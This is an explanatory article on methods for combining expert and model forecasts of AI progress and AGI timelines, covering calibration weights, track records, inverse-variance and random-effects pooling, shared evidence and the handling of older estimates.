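The choice of score also matters, because weighting by calibration can favour a different expert than weighting by Brier score. Nane and Cooke imagine two people who each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives the same spread of probabilities, but it rains on 1% of the days given a chance below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly.

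### Learned weights with plenty of data

Language models can answer far more questions than human experts, which makes it easier to learn weights from their past forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used forecasts of real events by 70 language-model forecasters. They formed 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 yes-or-no questions that every member had answered. In each group they set aside the most accurate forecaster and paired up the others, which gave 1,121 pairs in total. They learned each pair's weights from half the questions and tested them on the other half.

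| Rule | Pairs at least as accurate as the group's best forecaster | Pairs at least as accurate as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28% | 96% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6% | 66% |
| Average of log odds, learned weights | 7% | 91% |
| Average of log odds, equal weights | 5% | 61% |

Learning the weights clearly helped, but they don't have to add up to 1. If both models predict "yes" too often, the rule can give each a weight of 0.4, which lowers every combined forecast by a fifth. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a shared bias rather than from weighting one model more than another. Peng and colleagues report, however, that recalibrating the individual models could not generally explain their results.

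The test was also easier than real forecasting. Peng and colleagues split the questions at random rather than by date, so the weights came from the same period as the test questions, and parts of one question could appear in both halves. They also identified each group's best forecaster from the test results. A compiler has to choose weights before the events happen, often using ten past questions instead of 500.

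A compiler can also use past performance more crudely, to decide whom to include. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best forecasting bots scored 0.26 points per question below a team of professional forecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. Leaving out weak forecasters can evidently improve a combined forecast a great deal, even if the compiler can't rank the good ones.

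### What could serve as test questions for AI?

Cooke and colleagues suggest thinking of the measurement one would like to make but can't, then looking for similar existing measurements. For AI, the questions could cover next year's benchmark scores, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, company revenues, or the share of working time in which people use AI. Finding good questions takes effort, and in the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing them.

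AI questions are also unlikely to be independent, although the classical model assumes they are. If models improve faster than expected, results in mathematics, programming and revenue will probably all exceed the forecasts. Expert V's five answers that were too low could all come from a single mistake about the pace of progress.

One way to allow for this is to reduce *N* in the calibration formula. If the ten questions contain only as much independent evidence as two, V's calibration score rises from 0.0006 to 0.32, U's from 0.10 to 0.74 and T's from 0.83 to 0.98. Without a cut-off, U would then get 48% of the weight, T 31% and V 21%. Before *N* was reduced, the same answers gave T four-fifths of the weight. The compiler can only guess how much independent evidence the questions contain.

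Benchmarks also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release. After that, the scores no longer distinguish someone who expected rapid progress from someone who expected even more.

There may be no good test questions for forecasts of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". When compilers have no usable scores, they sometimes set weights by judgment, as Epoch AI's staff did for timelines.

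### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

The most systematic comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 experts and superforecasters took part between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

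Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table, based on Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome.

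| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but both groups underestimated progress. With equal weights, the average probability is 17%. Giving the experts all the weight would have raised it to just under 25%. No set of weights could have raised it further, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest estimate in it.

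On climate technology, however, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. These were experts on climate, not AI, but the pattern suggests that specialists may simply expect more progress in their own technology. That tendency would have made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate because AI happened to advance quickly.

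Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. Members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. The median of the participants' forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap of 0.18 between the best and worst groups in the tournament. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", and even the median didn't beat the second. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules.

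LEAP's forecasts are more recent, but few have been scored. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Later scores could be lower because the problems change over time, but this result guarantees that the final figure will be at least 33%. The experts underestimated progress by a wide margin, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five solutions added only two to the total.

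Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups over about 18 months. Benjamin Todd is himself a member of LEAP and scored his own forecasts as well. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts were also too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of his comparisons are:

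| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI apparently solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it |

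Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges or on course to be, and the other two were much too slow. He attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts lay halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Todd chose the comparisons himself, and many depend on the same trend, so they are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. He also did the scoring in October 2026. A forecast for the end of that year can prove too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can prove too high only when the year ends, so scoring early finds underestimates first. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high, is still unresolved.

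### Does a good record carry over to AGI and extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of extinction and other long-term risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters give similar estimates of these risks, weighting them by accuracy will hardly change the combined estimate.

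Skill may still matter despite this result. Scores based on 38 questions are partly luck, which weakens any correlation, and the participants were a selected group who differed less in skill than the general public. But the tournament provides no evidence to justify favouring either the more worried or the less worried forecasters when compiling a range.

Records on benchmarks are more relevant to AGI dates, since reaching AGI will presumably require high scores on many of them. Someone who repeatedly underestimates such scores may well expect AGI too late. But Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Forecasters can misjudge what AI can do and still be right about how slowly the economy changes. LEAP's definition of AGI also includes commercial conditions, so a good record on benchmarks covers only part of what a forecaster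 has to judge.

Forecasting skill persists over fairly short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as other forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a considerable advantage, but the horizon is less than a year.

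Skill at one type of question also may not carry over to another. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

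For AGI dates, a compiler can reasonably start with equal weights for experts and superforecasters, leave out groups with clearly poor records, and make only small adjustments for accuracy. A simple method is to average the equal weights with the performance weights. For T, U and V, this would lower T's weight from 80% to 57% and raise V's from zero to 17%. For extinction, there is little reason to depart from equal weights.

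### Financial interest and selective publication

Giving company leaders less weight because of their financial interest can make the combined estimate worse. Suppose a company leader says that a milestone is 6 months away, an outsider says 24 months, and it takes 12. The average of their estimates is 15 months. Cutting the leader's weight from half to a quarter moves the average to 19.5 months, which is further from the truth, because the leader's estimate was biased but still closer than the outsider's.

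When the direction and size of a bias are known, it is better to correct for it. Todd says that anyone who took company leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This correction at most triples a leader's figure, and it keeps the information in it. But Todd worked out the rule after the fact, from about 18 months of predictions, and there is no evidence that it would hold for a prediction of AGI in five years.

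A compiler can also separate what insiders have observed from what they predict. A company's report that its unreleased model completed a month-long research project is evidence that outside forecasters can use, especially if an independent evaluator confirms it. The company's predicted date for AGI also depends on its judgment, which its interests may influence. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which AI companies measure how far AI is automating their own research, in formats they could share if necessary, while forecasting institutions stay independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

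Safety organizations and prominent critics, like companies, may depend on a particular view for funding or reputation. Asking about these interests only for forecasts with early dates, or only for those with late dates, would itself introduce bias.

Selective publication is harder to correct, because a compiler can't reweight forecasts that were never published. Suppose that only those of the five invented forecasters, A to E, with medians before 2040 publish their forecasts. The compiler then finds only A's 2031 and B's 2036 and puts the central date between them, although the median for all five is 2042. The best remedy is surveys and panels that ask everyone the same question, whether or not they would have published an answer.

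Track records have the same problem. If 64 commentators each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, we would expect one of them to get all six right, and that person is the most likely to advertise the result. Collecting only famous predictions also introduces bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, of which only one had come true. The four misses included claims by company leaders about what AI would do by the end of 2025. Its assessment is harsher than Todd's partly because it counts a bold prediction that comes true a few months late as a complete miss. A fair record would include all of a person's dated predictions and show how far off each one was.

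## How do stated confidence and shared evidence change the weights?

Track records are a weak guide to who will be right about AGI, so a compiler may look instead at how confident the forecasters are, since more confident forecasters seem to know more. But a forecast of AGI in 2029, give or take two years, deserves more weight than one of 2050, give or take 15, only if the narrower range is accurate. Even then, it adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the other forecasts.

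### Two kinds of confidence

A forecaster expresses confidence through the width of an interval. A compiler can also rate how far to trust an estimate record. The two can conflict, because a very narrow interval for a distant date is often a reason to rate a record low.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project weighted its own methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive. The three methods used different trends: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up that company's software engineers. Each author gave the methods weights, and the project combined the results in a weighted mixture. Uplift got the most weight. One reason, unrelated to how narrow a range of dates the method produces, was that it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide than how much revenue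 it would bring in.

### Weighting by stated width

Inverse-variance weighting uses only the stated intervals. If forecaster *i* states a standard deviation of *σ*ᵢ, the weight and the combined standard deviation are:

*w*ᵢ = (1/*σ*ᵢ²) / (1/*σ*₁² + … + 1/*σ*ₙ²)

*σ*(combined) = 1 / √(1/*σ*₁² + … + 1/*σ*ₙ²)

Like weights based on past errors, these weights are best only if the forecasters' errors are independent and as large as the forecasters state, and their forecasts don't tend to be too early or too late.

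| Median | Standard deviation | 1/*σ*² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2 years | 0.2500 | 88.6% |
| 2035 | 6 years | 0.0278 | 9.8% |
| 2050 | 15 years | 0.0044 | 1.6% |

The combined date is about 2030, plus or minus 1.9 years, compared with 2038 if the three forecasters have equal weight. Treating the combined estimate as a bell curve gives less than a 1% chance of arrival after 2035, although one forecaster puts that chance at 50% and another at 84%.

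The narrowest interval largely determines the combined date, even if that forecaster's confidence is unjustified. If the forecasters who gave 2029 and 2050 swapped standard deviations, the combined date would be 2048. Even if a low rating cut the 2029 forecaster's weight to a quarter before rescaling, that person would still have 66% of the total.

The same thing can happen when a compiler combines one person's forecast with a large survey. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is the interquartile range divided by 1.35. LEAP's conditional range for AGI, from 2039 to 2065, gives a standard deviation of about 19 years. One person who states a standard deviation of 2 years would get more than 90 times the weight of the whole panel.

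### Allowing for real differences between sources

A random-effects model limits this dominance. It adds the same variance, *τ*², to every source to represent differences that the stated intervals don't explain:

*w*ᵢ ∝ 1/(*σ*ᵢ² + *τ*²)

The most common way to estimate *τ*² (the DerSimonian–Laird method) starts by measuring how far the medians lie from the inverse-variance average, relative to the stated widths:

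*Q* = Σ (median of *i* − average)² / *σ*ᵢ²

If the stated errors explained all the disagreement, *Q* would average *n* − 1, which is 2 for three sources. Here it is 2.72, an excess of 0.72. Dividing that excess by 0.058, a factor that depends only on the stated widths, gives a *τ*² of about 12.4, or a *τ* of 3.5 years. The weights become 71%, 24% and 5%.

| Method | Combined date | Plus or minus |
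|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance | 2029.9 | 1.9 years |
| Random effects | 2031.5 | 3.4 years |
| Average of the medians, equal weights | 2038 | 5.4 years |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2038 | 12.9 years |

In the first three rows, the last column is the standard error of an average, assuming independent errors. In the last row it is the spread of the dates themselves, including the disagreement between forecasters.

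The model estimates a real difference (*τ*) of only 3.5 years between sources whose medians are up to 21 years apart, because the 2050 forecaster stated so wide a range that most of the gap could be chance. If that forecaster had stated an uncertainty of 6 years instead of 15, *τ* would rise to about 10 years and the combined date would move to 2037.

Random-effects models are common in medicine, where the true effect of a drug can differ from one trial to another. AI will pass a given test on only one date, so the "real differences" between forecasts have to be the sources' lasting tendencies to predict too early or too late. The model assumes that these tendencies follow a single bell curve centered on zero, so if every source predicts too late a date, the combined estimate will be too late as well. The model still assumes that the stated widths are right and the errors are independent.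 Three sources are also far too few to estimate *τ* well.

### Stated intervals are often too narrow

The best evidence of overconfidence is that most experts in Cooke and colleagues' studies were poorly calibrated, even on questions from their own fields.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. One such surprise proves little, because even calibrated forecasters should see events they gave a 4% chance about once in 25 tries, and the 1.7 is itself an uncertain estimate.

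The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that growth in benchmark scores is 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's researchers would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The wider range makes sense because a confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not the chance that the scores are a poor measure of progress.

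Compilers can widen intervals in several ways, which affect the weights differently. Suppose a forecaster's past 50% intervals contained the truth only 30% of the time. If the forecast is a bell curve, multiplying its standard deviation by 1.75 would correct this. But if the compiler applies the same factor to all three forecasters, the weights don't change. The combined date is still about 2030, now plus or minus 3.3 years.

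Setting a minimum standard deviation changes the weights. If the compiler sets it at 6 years, the forecasters at 2029 and 2035 get equal weight, and the result is 2033, plus or minus 4.1 years. Linear pooling can also widen the result.

Forecasters sometimes adjust their models' estimates themselves. In the August update, Brendan Halstead thought his model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he cut these to 60% and 80%. This roughly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his own dates later to allow for unknown errors in the model. He had also moved an earlier model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 for the same reason, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to correct.

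Both adjustments allowed mainly for AI arriving later than the model predicted. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. (AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.) Moving a forecast later doesn't allow for AI arriving earlier than expected, so a compiler who doubts an interval should normally widen it on both sides.

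### How much are ten sources worth?

Suppose *n* forecasters each have a typical error of *σ*, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and if *ρ* is 1, they all miss by the same amount in the same direction.

To find the variance of their average, square the sum of the errors and divide by *n*². The square contains *n* terms with one person's error squared, each averaging *σ*², and *n*(*n* − 1) products of two people's errors, each averaging *ρσ*²:

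Variance of the average = [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

Independent forecasters would give *σ*²/*n*. The effective number of independent sources is therefore:

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
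| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If each forecaster typically misses by 10 years, the average of ten independent forecasts typically misses by 3.2 years. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by 7.4 years, and adding more forecasters can't bring that below 7.1. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for normally distributed errors and found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

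*Combining Overlapping Information* studies how to combine expert opinions that are dependent because the experts share information. For example, if two forecasters each average ten equally noisy measurements, and five of those are the same, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together they have 15 different measurements, but the average of their forecasts is only as accurate as the average of about 13 separate measurements, because it gives each shared measurement twice the weight of an unshared one.

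Correlation can also make a weight negative. If the errors in the forecasts of 2029 and 2035, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 years, have a correlation of 0.5, the weights that minimize the expected squared error are 107% and −7%. These put the combined date in the middle of 2028, earlier than either forecast. This happens because the less accurate forecaster tends to make the same mistakes on a larger scale, so a later date from that person suggests that both are too late. The weights are correct if the compiler knows the standard deviations and the correlation exactly. When these are guesses, it is safer to rule out negative weights.

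The spread of the medians gives a rough estimate of the correlation *ρ*. For calibrated forecasters with the same typical error *σ*, the variance of the medians is on average *σ*²(1 − *ρ*). If everyone states a standard deviation of 10 years and the medians have a standard deviation of 7 years, then *ρ* is about 1 − 49/100, or 0.51. If the forecasters are overconfident, the true correlation is higher.

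### How AI forecasts share evidence

Many forecasts use METR's task-length trend, which tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Partly because of new METR data, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two revisions largely reflect the same new evidence.

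The post *METR Time Horizons* takes the same trend as a sign that AGI may be about three years away. Another forecaster's update, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also cites METR's doubling times, along with other benchmarks and evidence.

Suppose three forecasters assume that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, but think that AI needs 3, 6 and 9 more doublings to automate coding. Their dates are 12, 24 and 36 months away, with an average of 24. If the length really doubles every six months, the dates become 18, 36 and 54 months away, with an average of 36. Although the forecasts differ, they all use the same doubling time, so averaging them does not reduce the error it causes.

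METR's November report had a similar effect. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest source for their new forecast, in which every author expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, also describes new predictions that the researcher Paul Christiano and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made in response to the report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the report to project superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

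METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outside forecasters therefore can't check the interpretation they all rely on. OpenAI later published richer data about its own models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

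Sceptics can share evidence too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that well-known charts of a coming AI takeoff often use the same METR concept and data. He prefers data from OpenAI and Google on real work, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. These data are valuable because they are different evidence, but ten sceptical forecasts based on them would overlap as much as ten based on METR's trend.

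### Forecasters who read each other

Forecasters also adjust their estimates to those of people they respect. In the August update, Kokotajlo put the doubling time for coding uplift at five months, although surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested about three and a half. He said he was partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments on her post. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then, after checking, closer to Lifland's.

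Suppose P privately expects 2030 and Q expects 2040. If P moves halfway towards Q and publishes 2035, the average of the published forecasts is 2037.5, which gives Q's view 75% of the weight. P's published forecast may well be more accurate than the private one, because it uses more information. But the private forecast is the better input for an average, so a survey should ask what respondents thought before considering other people's forecasts.

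Models can also overlap. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model, which METR published, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so the two should not count as independent. An overview can also repeat evidence already counted, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* may do, since its sources include both METR's trend and the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

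The AI Futures Project's three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. He described the methods as independent, but all three rely on the same model's projection of AI progress, and the same people chose the inputs. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simpler uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three methods are worth about 1.2 independent estimates.

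The same person can also be counted twice. Todd publishes his own forecasts and belongs to the LEAP panel, but the panel has hundreds of members, so the extra influence he gets through it is negligible. The effect is larger in a small group. If a compiler gives equal weight to a five-person group's forecast and to the separate forecasts of two of its members, each of those two gets 40% of the total weight and each of the other three gets less than 7%.

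### Sharing weight within a group

A practical remedy is to group the records by their main evidence and limit the weight of each group. Suppose ten forecasters have the same typical error. Seven base their forecasts on METR's trend and all have medians of 2029, while the other three have separate evidence and medians of 2040.

| Treatment of the seven | Their total weight | Combined date |
|---|---|---|
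| Seven independent sources | 70% | 2032 |
| Correlation of 0.3 (2.5 sources) | 45% | 2035 |
| Correlation of 0.7 (1.3 sources) | 31% | 2037 |
| One source | 25% | 2037 |

The compiler usually has to guess the correlation, so trying at least two values is worthwhile. Here, the choice between 0.3 and 0.7 matters less than whether the seven forecasters are treated as a group. The group should get more weight if METR's trend is better evidence than what the other three forecasters have, but not because many people cite it.

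Dependence also determines how far to extremize a combined probability, or move it further towards 0 or 1. Separate evidence justifies this and shared evidence doesn't, but most groups have some of each. Suppose five forecasters all start at 50% and end at 80%. If everyone shares a fraction *s* of the evidence (measured in log odds), the correct factor for *n* forecasters is:

*d* = *s* + *n*(1 − *s*)

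| Share of evidence in common | Correct factor | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.9% |
| Half | 3 | 98.5% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 87% |
| All | 1 | 80% |

A compiler who used a factor of 2.5 when all the evidence was shared would report 97% instead of 80%. This mistake is more tempting when the forecasters closely agree, but close agreement may mean they have read the same material.

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If several forecasters gave 65% after reading the METR report, extremizing their average by a factor of 2.5 would raise it to 82%. The extra 17 points would come almost entirely from counting the same report several times.

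## How should older estimates be treated?

Anyone combining estimates has to decide how quickly to discount them as they age. METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and within five days the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts at least a year earlier. Estimates made before the report don't take it into account, and the older they are, the more evidence they miss. But some old estimates come from people who would still give the same answer and have had no reason to publish again.

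### Three dates for one estimate

Each estimate has a date when the forecaster made it, a date when it was published and a date it refers to. Only the first shows what the forecaster could have known. Respondents answered AI Impacts' fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. A list sorted by publication date would put it after LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026, even though those were made 16 months later. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", so anyone compiling estimates then had to use the 2023 survey.

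A paper's date can be many years later than the estimates in it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) gives a median between 2040 and 2050, which looks like a typical recent forecast, but its respondents answered in 2012 and 2013, about a decade before ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom first published the paper in 2016 and posted it to an online archive in 2025.

A web page can carry an earlier date than the survey it describes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is dated 17 August 2023, but the survey took place that October. A title can also suggest an outdated estimate. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes AI passing the human level in mid-2027, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges that Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out.

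The evidence may change even while a survey is open. LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's median therefore combines answers from people who could have seen this result with answers from people who couldn't.

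When a forecaster gives a number of years, the compiler has to count from the date of the answer. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 37 years, which means 2059. Counting from 2026 would wrongly move the forecast to 2063.

### How fast the medians have moved

Portfolio lists the HLMI medians from all four surveys:

| Survey answered | Median year | Years away |
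|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years, eight because time passed and 19 because answers changed. Most of that change in answers happened between 2022 and 2023. In the previous six years, the median had moved by only two years.

Answers to the survey's other questions also moved. The median for full automation of labor went from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The median probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two surveys. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers, and a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next.

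Individual forecasts have been less steady. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, from about 2023 to April 2026. Most moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

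The tracker is more reliable for the direction of changes in forecasts than for their exact size. FutureSearch rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so one made in January 2026 can appear under late 2025. It also says that some of the forecasters' definitions match its own only loosely. But the Metaculus figures that 80,000 Hours cites agree with the tracker about the direction of change in 2025. The year for a 25% chance of AGI moved from 2027, in a forecast from January 2025 or earlier, to 2029 in February 2026.

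The AI Futures Project has published the most frequent revisions, but its headline milestone changed during the year:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Before 2029 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

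The April and November dates are for different events, so subtracting one from the other would not measure how far a forecast moved. A superhuman AI researcher should be at least as hard to build as an automated coder, so a consistent forecaster can't expect the coder to arrive later. Kokotajlo's date for the coder must therefore have moved earlier by at least six months since April, and Lifland's by at least two and a half years.

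Some of these revisions reflect new judgments about the target. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for an automated coder because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He now thought such a coder would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, instead of three, with 80% success. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

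### Did people change their minds?

A survey's combined estimate can change even if nobody's opinion does. Suppose academics expect AGI in 2050 and people in industry expect it in 2035. If half the respondents come from each group, the average is between 2042 and 2043. If three-quarters of the next survey's respondents work in industry, the average is about 2039, almost four years earlier, only because the mix of respondents changed.

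The AI Impacts surveys are vulnerable to this problem. For the 2024 survey, the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. A fast-growing field has many new authors each year, so newcomers may account for some of the change in the medians. They seem unlikely to have caused most of the 12-year jump between 2022 and 2023, but the medians alone can't rule it out.

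LEAP avoids this problem because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in its first survey, in summer 2025, and again in its eighth. They forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with 7 for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels.

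| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average expected level | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters' average expected level | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

These changes are small. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The large falls suggest that many of the large rises were noise too, since people rarely give identical probabilities when they answer the same question twice, nine months apart. Although the average changed little, the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose more clearly, from 38% to 53%.

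This comparison concerns AI's impact by 2040, so it doesn't show how far the panel's AGI dates moved. LEAP asked for those only in the eighth survey. The 264 people who answered twice may also differ from those who dropped out. Still, in the same nine months, several forecasters in FutureSearch's tracker moved their forecasts later and then earlier again, while most of the panel gave roughly the same answers. People who publish frequent forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly expert opinion in general is changing.

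### Keeping only the latest estimate

The simplest treatment is to use only each source's most recent estimate. This is right if the new estimate accounts for everything the old one was based on. Averaging Kokotajlo's January and April medians for the automated coder gives early 2029, which was not his median in either month.

A newer estimate replaces an older one only if both answer the same question. The AI Futures Project's November forecast for the superhuman AI researcher replaces its August forecast, but the latest forecast for the automated coder remains valid as a separate record. Cotra describes her projection of superintelligence within a year as a naive extrapolation, so it isn't a new median and shouldn't replace her entry in the tracker.

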